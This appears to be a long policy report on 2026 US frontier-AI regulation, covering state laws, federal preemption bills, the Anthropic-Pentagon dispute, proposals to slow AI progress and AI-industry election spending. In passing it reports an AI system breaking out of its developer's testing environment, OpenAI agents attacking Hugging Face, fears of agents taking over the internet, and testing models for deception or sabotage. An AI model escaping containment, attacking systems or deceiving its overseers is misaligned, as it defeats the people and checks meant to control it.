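New York could provide an easier test of OpenAI's policy. MultiState expects safety advocates to push for adding audits to the existing laws. A New York bill that copied the Illinois audit would make New York's law stricter and the three states' laws more alike, so a company that wants matching laws should support it. If OpenAI opposed the bill or quietly asked Hochul to weaken it, critics would have good evidence that the company cares more about keeping requirements low than about making state laws match.

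Anthropic would face a harder choice over a state that copied California's law without adding an audit requirement. Fernandez has said that transparency and self-reporting are no longer sufficient, but residents would still gain something from the law, and advocates could build on it. Anthropic would also have to show that it can oppose a bad addition. If another state required its own evaluations every 90 days, by evaluators from its own approved list, using forms that Massachusetts would not accept, developers would pay twice for much the same information. Anthropic could keep its policy of seeking stricter laws and still ask that state to accept the Massachusetts reports, which is the kind of harmonization OpenAI says it wants.

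## Federal law, national security and the pace of AI development

Congress could end the argument in Massachusetts by overriding the rules of that state, California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they would eventually prefer a federal law. They disagree about how strong it must be before it replaces state rules, and about whether the government should be able to stop a dangerous model.

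### Trump's order and Obernolte's offer

President Trump first tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reports that a leaked draft of the order criticized California's SB 53 but the signed version did not. Trump also promised in the order that his administration's proposed federal law would not override state child safety laws.

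A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The task force would have to persuade a court that a state had violated the Constitution or a federal statute, and no federal statute covered frontier safety. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Pritzker still signed SB 315 in July. Transformer had predicted that Democratic states would probably ignore the order while lawsuits dragged on. It added that the AI industry had not asked for the order and that the order was likely to make the rules less certain.

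Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered more in May 2026, proposing mandatory federal transparency rules in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws, though he seemed to rule out mandatory safety standards. For frontier safety alone, this would have been close to an even trade when only California and New York had frontier safety laws, since both laws are mainly about transparency.

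After the Illinois House passed SB 315, the same trade would have meant giving up annual audits. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that safety advocates have "a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". The newsletter concluded that any federal deal would now have to include audits.

### The bills from Obernolte and Trahan

Eight days after the Illinois vote, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It did include audits, which Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* judged stronger than those in Illinois. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, would license the auditors, who would assess both whether a company had followed its own framework and whether its precautions were adequate.

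If the developer in the gas attack had promised only its short questionnaire, a federal auditor could call this inadequate and recommend that the company hire chemists. The draft did not require companies to follow such advice, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would.

The federal audits probably did not come from the Illinois law, because the federal draft ran to 269 pages and most of it must have been written before the Illinois vote. The law probably had more effect on what negotiators could later remove, since removing the audits would now leave Illinois residents with less protection than their state had given them.

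In return for the new duties, states would lose the power to regulate the "development" of AI models for three years, but could still regulate their "deployment". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could displace all three state frontier laws. Development is also hard to distinguish from deployment. If a state required companies to test chatbots for harm to children before releasing them, a developer could argue that the rule regulated development. Transformer reported that the clause might block some child safety bills without putting an adequate federal rule in their place.

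The audits and transparency duties would expire along with the freeze on state laws unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. That would keep a bad bargain from becoming permanent. But if Congress let both lapse, companies could have no federal duties while states were still rebuilding their own laws.

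Groups representing industry, civil society and labor quickly opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the trade was worth making. He argued that passing the bill would start building the federal expertise the country needs, and that waiting for a better Congress would take time. Faster AI progress strengthens both his argument and the argument against a three-year freeze, during which states would be unable to respond to that progress.

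Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Its requirements vary with a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, who cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The bill would still override the three state frontier laws, but it expressly exempts child safety laws.

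Progress after that was slow. Obernolte pushed for a committee vote in September. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*, a separate framework in the Senate Commerce Committee had already stalled by August because Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Anthropic had disagreements with it. In September, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported that senators were still divided over how far a bill should go.

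Cantwell had her own framework by October. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response from the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal law must override state law because experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. The evidence for this is weaker in frontier safety, because one compliance program can cover all three states. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

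### What each company wants from Congress

Under OpenAI's June blueprint, a comprehensive federal framework would replace state frontier laws, and CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models. But OpenAI says CAISI should not be able to "approve or block deployments".

Anthropic's June framework sets a more demanding condition for overriding state law, requiring the federal regime to be at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes. Even then, Anthropic wants the override limited to specific subjects, such as testing for catastrophic risks and licensing evaluators, and it wants courts to resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states. Under one of the framework's options for blocking dangerous models, an agency facing an imminent catastrophe could restrict a model before a court ruled, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

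The difference would matter if a federal test went badly. Suppose CAISI found that a new model could guide a beginner through making a contagious virus. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could report the finding, but the company would decide whether to release the model. Few companies would go ahead after such a warning, partly because victims could use it to prove recklessness. But a company that was short of money and about to lose its lead might persuade itself that its safeguards were good enough. Under the stronger versions of Anthropic's framework, the government could block the release.

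### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had its own reasons to worry about how a government would use such a power. Early in 2026 the Defense Department pressed the company to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors.

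OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Altman said it included protections on the same two subjects. He had told CNBC that day that he mostly trusted Anthropic and thought it really cared about safety, and he opposed the supply-chain label. In a memo to staff that The Information obtained, Amodei called OpenAI's account of its deal "straight up lies" and its protections "safety theater". He later apologized for the memo's tone, and Altman conceded that the timing of his deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

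The relationship between Anthropic and the government later improved. In late May, Transformer reported that the two sides were negotiating a new contract for classified work. The contract would reportedly leave out the "all lawful use" clause and bar the government from using the model on Americans' data.

The quarrel helps explain why the companies were on such bad terms when Wired reported their split over SB 3444 in April. But the policy differences behind the split were older. Lehane had proposed the bill's compliance routes to California the previous August, and Anthropic had been defending liability since 2024. The quarrel had a clearer effect on Anthropic's view of federal power. The administration had tried to punish the company over the terms of a contract, and Anthropic might reasonably fear that officials would use a power over dangerous models the same way.

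The administration has also set up a testing program for frontier models without Congress. In June, Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit models for a 30-day review before release, and OpenAI said it would comply. The White House finished the detailed rules in August but showed them only to leaders of some AI companies. According to Transformer, the rules encourage companies to share a model as close to its public release as possible and require employees to stop using the model once the company has shared it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, pointed out that this could lead companies to run earlier, less safe versions internally. Outside experts could have caught this if the White House had published the rules.

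### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Many safety advocates who had sided with Anthropic on state legislation were appalled.

The draft would let the Commerce Department seek to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, writes that the risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If that list is complete, the department could not act against a model that helped people make poison gas.

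Suppose instead that an outside evaluator finds that a model already on sale can help a beginner make a deadly virus. The evaluator has 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. The department must then prepare its own case and take it to a federal court, which decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court must also consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

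States could not step in while the court deliberated. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, much as the FRONTIER Act would. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which that Act would not do. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

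The draft was also weak on evaluators. They could certify their own qualifications and take payment from the developers they examined, and the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned of "evaluator shopping" in its June framework and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

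| | OpenAI's June blueprint | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| When federal law would override state frontier laws | Once a comprehensive federal framework is in place | Only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework | If the draft became law |
| Who would examine models | CAISI | Independent evaluators, perhaps a government agency later | Independent evaluators |
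| Could the government stop a release? | CAISI could not | Yes, by one of several possible procedures | Yes, if a federal court agreed |
| Victims' existing claims | No blanket safe harbor for severe harms | Preserved | State common law on liability preserved |

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his response. Cimino admitted that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. He pointed out that some members of Congress will not support a safety bill unless it limits regulation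 somewhere.

Cimino said that courts should act quickly to block a model in an emergency, as they can under workplace safety law, but that this power needed safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz answered that under workplace safety law the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. The comparison therefore supports a faster procedure than the one critics found in Anthropic's draft. A judge could suspend the model for a few days and hear the developer's objections afterward, which would still protect the company from an official with a grudge.

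The critics were right on their main point, that the draft did not provide the rigorous federal regime Anthropic had made a condition of preemption in June. In April the company had objected to SB 3444 because it gave developers a lot and required little in return. Its own bill had a similar imbalance, although it would have left the gas attack families free to sue. Like OpenAI with the liability shield, Anthropic promised to change course only after public criticism.

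Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. The draft also gave the government some power to stop a model, whereas OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI none.

### Two plans for slowing down

In September, a month before the leak, Amodei had called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with equally bad aims could take over the entire internet. He acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

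Amodei thought that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. As a first step, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he wanted governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow. A slowdown could help the leader if it stopped rivals from catching up, but it could hurt the leader most if the limits applied only to the strongest models.

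Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), relies less on voluntary action. It outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

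Today, if a developer finished a model in March that was far better at AI research than its predecessor, it could put thousands of copies to work on the next model the same day. Under Amodei's plan, the copies could not start until May or June, giving evaluators time to look for signs that the model deceived its users or sabotaged its work. The plan would be much stronger than the October draft, which had no such wait. Cimino had said the ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into legislation.

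On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

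OpenAI's plan has an advantage over a fixed wait because its limit would stay in place until the company had shown that its safeguards worked. If evaluators needed six months to decide whether a model was safe, a 90-day wait would end too soon unless the government intervened. But it is hard to decide who should judge the safeguards. If the companies judged one another, each would have a reason to be lenient, because its own model might be judged next.

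The plan also needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower scores are better. But a model can become much better at hacking with little change in how well it predicts ordinary text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar objection on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and added that companies could easily game the measure. Amodei's plan also requires measuring ability, since someone would have to decide when a new model was "much stronger" than the last.

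Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also violate antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. In May, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute had asked federal antitrust authorities to let OpenAI and Anthropic work together on safety evaluations without that risk, Transformer reported. An agreement to limit what the models can do would go much further than shared testing, so OpenAI's plan would probably need government support too.

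The two plans partly reflect the companies' disagreement over state laws. Anthropic supported giving outsiders more power over developers in Illinois and Massachusetts, and Amodei now wants Congress to do the same. OpenAI accepted outside audits in Illinois, but its blueprint and its November plan both leave more of the decision to release a model with the companies. The main exception is the leaked draft, which showed that Anthropic would also accept a weak check on developers when the federal government applied it.

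The companies also cooperate when their interests align. In November, both signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with eight other companies and six countries. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had made a more concrete request in June, urging Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA to make it harder for terrorists to buy the materials for a bioweapon. That rule would be useful, and it was easy for the three men to support because it would mostly regulate another industry.

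## Election spending by the companies and their leaders

Some leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic spent money to influence congressional elections while their companies argued over what Congress should pass. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The group, which wants much tighter limits on election money, counts company funds and personal gifts together. Separating them is better when judging the two companies, because a donation from OpenAI's president is weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy than a donation from OpenAI would be.

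Much of the money went to two rival networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. Public First, which started a few months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards and doesn't want Congress to freeze state laws without an adequate federal replacement. Each network has one arm that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans.

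### How a donor can stay hidden

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them. It must also report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A nonprofit organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code does not have to name its donors publicly. It can run advertisements about political issues and give money to super PACs, as long as election work is not its main purpose.

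Suppose a wealthy engineer gives $2 million to one of these nonprofits, and a month later the nonprofit gives $2 million to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor, and the engineer's name appears nowhere. Critics call this kind of funding "dark money".

Both networks include such a nonprofit. Leading the Future's is Build American AI, which began in October 2025 with plans to spend millions of dollars on advertising for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). By April 2026, Leading the Future said it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports. But Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, lists only about $76 million in outside gifts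 to the network's super PACs. The other $64 million or so could be pledges that donors had not yet paid or gifts to Build American AI, but public records can't show which.

Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, is a much larger part of its network's election work. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, which draw on FEC filings, show that the nonprofit had given about $23 million to the network's Democratic and Republican arms by the end of September, most of what the two arms had raised. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the group, has said its donors include employees of OpenAI and Google, but he has not published a list.

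The untraceable money is awkward for a group that campaigns for AI companies to be more open. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* made that criticism in the spring, when the amount was at least $5.5 million. It has since roughly quadrupled.

### Leading the Future and OpenAI

Four people gave nearly all the money that Leading the Future's super PACs have disclosed. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each on September 12, 2025. According to the Brennan Center, the Brockmans gave another $25 million that month to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

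The filings list no gift from OpenAI itself to Leading the Future's super PACs. They don't rule out that OpenAI gave money to Build American AI, but nothing in the public record suggests it did.

OpenAI publicly distanced itself from Leading the Future in mid-May 2026, the same week it disavowed the liability shield in SB 3444. Later that month, Transformer reported, Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way". Lehane runs OpenAI's campaign on state laws, so the company's political work was not completely separate from that of its president, Brockman. But Lehane did not say he had told Brockman to fund Leading the Future.

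OpenAI distanced itself from Leading the Future eight months after the Brockmans' gift. In 2025 the company had asked the federal government to exempt AI companies from state rules, which is close to what the super PAC wants. By May OpenAI was supporting an Illinois audit law, and a super PAC that attacked legislators who wrote such laws had become an embarrassment.

Some OpenAI employees went further and gave at least $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that explicitly opposes Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. This is less than one percent of what the Brockmans gave, but it suggests that not everyone at the company shares Brockman's politics.

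In May, Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate Leading the Future's two party arms: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses them of paying suppliers through shell companies to hide how they spent their money. This is an allegation, not an FEC finding, and Campaign Legal Center dislikes super PACs in general.

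### Public First and Anthropic

Anthropic announced on February 12 that it was donating $20 million of its own money to Public First Action (Anthropic, 2026), and it announced another $20 million on July 21 (Anthropic, 2026). The company says the group can't use either gift to influence a federal, state or local election. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) was therefore wrong to say in February that Anthropic would spend the money backing candidates.

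But a gift with this restriction can still increase a group's election spending, because it frees up the group's other money. Suppose a group has $20 million of its own and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a donor then gives it $20 million for education only, the group can spend all of its own money on elections, doubling its election budget, and still spend more on education than it had planned. Nobody outside Public First Action knows whether Anthropic's gifts had this effect, which depends on how much the group would otherwise have spent on education.

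Public First Action said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so at least $60 million had come from other donors.

Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million on May 4 to the super PAC Public First, which could spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Citation Needed's *Public First* lists five other Anthropic employees who gave in June: Peter Lofgren ($999,900), Shauna Kravec ($500,000), Jan Leike ($400,000), Nicholas Joseph ($250,000) and Adam Jermyn ($5,000).

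Some of this money very probably paid for advertisements supporting Alex Bores of New York. Public First raised about $4.9 million and passed $4.05 million of it to the network's Democratic arm, the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent 81 percent of its advertising money supporting him.

Anthropic's leaders gave to different causes. Tom Brown, a co-founder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Republican senators. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) connects Brown's recent turn to Republican causes with the company's efforts to repair its relations with the Trump administration. The timing is consistent with this, but Brown may simply have Republican views. Anthropic's employees also fund a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which can give limited sums directly to candidates. It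 raised more than $275,000 in the second quarter, and its early spending slightly favored Republicans.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Company money | No disclosed gift to Leading the Future | $40 million to Public First Action, not for use in elections |
| Leaders' personal gifts | $25 million from the Brockmans to Leading the Future, and $25 million to MAGA Inc. | $1 million from Amodei to Public First; $250,000 from Brown to the Senate Leadership Fund |
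| Other employees' gifts | At least $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance | About $2.2 million to Public First; more than $275,000 to AnthroPAC in one quarter |
| Spending on federal races by the network those leaders funded | $37.6 million by Leading the Future | $26.4 million by Public First's two party arms |

By these figures, Anthropic spent more than OpenAI as a company, but OpenAI's president gave far more than Anthropic's chief executive. Each side can therefore make the other look worse by counting only company spending or only personal donations.

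### New York's 12th district

Bores, a state assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made defeating him its most expensive project. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, the group's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would limit the whole country's ability to lead on AI jobs and innovation.

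A new member of Congress has little power over AI law, so $8 million is a surprising amount to spend on keeping one out. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said she thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send "a message to other candidates" who were considering a position on AI regulation.

By February 19, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm was putting in $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The totals through May were $2.9 million against him and $4.2 million for him, according to FEC data collected by Guardrails Alliance. The final totals were $8.2 million against him and $15 million for him, so both networks did most of their spending in the last weeks before the June 23 vote.

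Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember. Leading the Future kept its main target out of Congress despite being outspent by almost two to one. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not get a congressman who opposed regulation.

It is unclear whether the attacks cost Bores the seat. He may have been losing anyway, in which case Public First's $15 million made a weak candidate look competitive. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said of Leading the Future's silence after the vote, "I think they know they were not responsible for it." That is a guess from someone on the other side, and a group might keep quiet about a win for other reasons, such as to avoid drawing attention to its donors.

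### South Carolina and the November results

After the New York primary, the AI networks became much more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that they had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future could have spent more. It had $31 million ready in July (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished the elections with just over $20 million.

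It spent heavily on only one competitive race, the Senate election in South Carolina, where it put about $5.2 million into supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Nearly half of this went through Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who favor data centers, which started running advertisements only in mid-October. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

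Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle. Most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Republicans its own side backed also lost.

Republicans who lost might have lost by the same margin without any AI money, because the party had other problems. Democrats won control of Congress, and *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes the result to a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined.

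Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits the issue with helping Democrats in key races. But people who dislike a data center near their home, or its effect on their electricity bill, may have no view on catastrophic risk, so the November results are poor evidence of how voters feel about laws like SB 315.

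### Whether the money worked

The spending looks much more successful in the primaries if judged by wins alone. White's *Election results* covers 88 seats where super PACs funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent money in the primaries. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80.

The groups often backed candidates who were already likely to win, so they might have had a similar record if they had spent nothing. Think Big, for example, spent $1.1 million supporting Ritchie Torres, a sitting congressman from the Bronx, where the winner of the Democratic primary is almost certain to win in November.

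White's figures are weak evidence of this. The groups got the result they wanted in 91 percent of the seats, but only 72 percent of the money was spent on the winning side. They did worse where they spent most, as one would expect if the cheap victories were mostly easy ones. However, the figures include cryptocurrency money, and a single very expensive race can greatly change the 72 percent figure.

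Both networks supported Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma. American Mission had spent about $221,000 on him by June 9, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), and Public First's Republican arm spent about $808,000. The two networks disagree about state AI laws, so his votes will disappoint at least one of them. Backing a likely winner can still be worth the money because the winner may remember who helped, and each network may have wanted access to him.

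The advertisements often had little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that American Mission ran for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate in Texas. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, but his victory doesn't show whether Republican voters in Texas want Congress to override state AI laws, because the advertisement didn't mention the issue.

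The real aim of the spending may have been to frighten other politicians, and election results would not show whether that worked. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said in July that many consultants were telling candidates to avoid the subject of AI so that no super PAC would spend millions against them. His statement is the best evidence that the threat worked on somebody, though he had a reason to emphasize it because he was urging his party to attack AI companies.

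The evidence from New York is weaker. Shortly after Leading the Future began advertising against Bores, Transformer reported that Hochul was considering a weaker version of his RAISE Act. But technology companies were lobbying her directly at the time, and she had her own doubts about the bill.

Other politicians spoke out because of the money. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticized AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His company's president was one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future.

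### Money and the states

Like Bores, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for Congress, seeking a seat in San Francisco. Transformer reported in May that Public First Action had given $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC opposing one of his rivals, Saikat Chakrabarti. The technology investors Garry Tan and Chris Larsen also back Abundant Future, so some of Wiener's help came from people with different reasons for opposing Chakrabarti.

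These contests could affect state legislation even though the seats are federal. Other legislators may want to write an AI safety law if doing so brings $15 million of support, but they may decide to work on something else if it also brings $8 million of attacks.

Both networks have also supported candidates for governor. Leading the Future funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, according to WYSU (2026). Public First Action backed Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee, who had opposed the attempt in Congress to block state AI laws. FEC filings do not cover direct gifts to candidates for state office, so they leave out some of the money that reaches the people who sign or veto state AI laws. Shultz had to search state databases to find Brown's $5,300 gift to Blackburn's campaign.

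In March, Think Big spent about $2.6 million on two Democratic congressional primaries in Illinois, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. The group supported Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. The spending did not visibly intimidate the state's legislators, and two months later the Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against it.

Lobbying probably affected the wording of the Illinois bills, SB 3444 and SB 315, more than these advertisements did, but the amount OpenAI and Anthropic spent on it is not public. State records can show that a company hired a lobbyist, and lobbyists must report what they spend on officials, such as meals and travel, but they do not have to report what their clients pay them.
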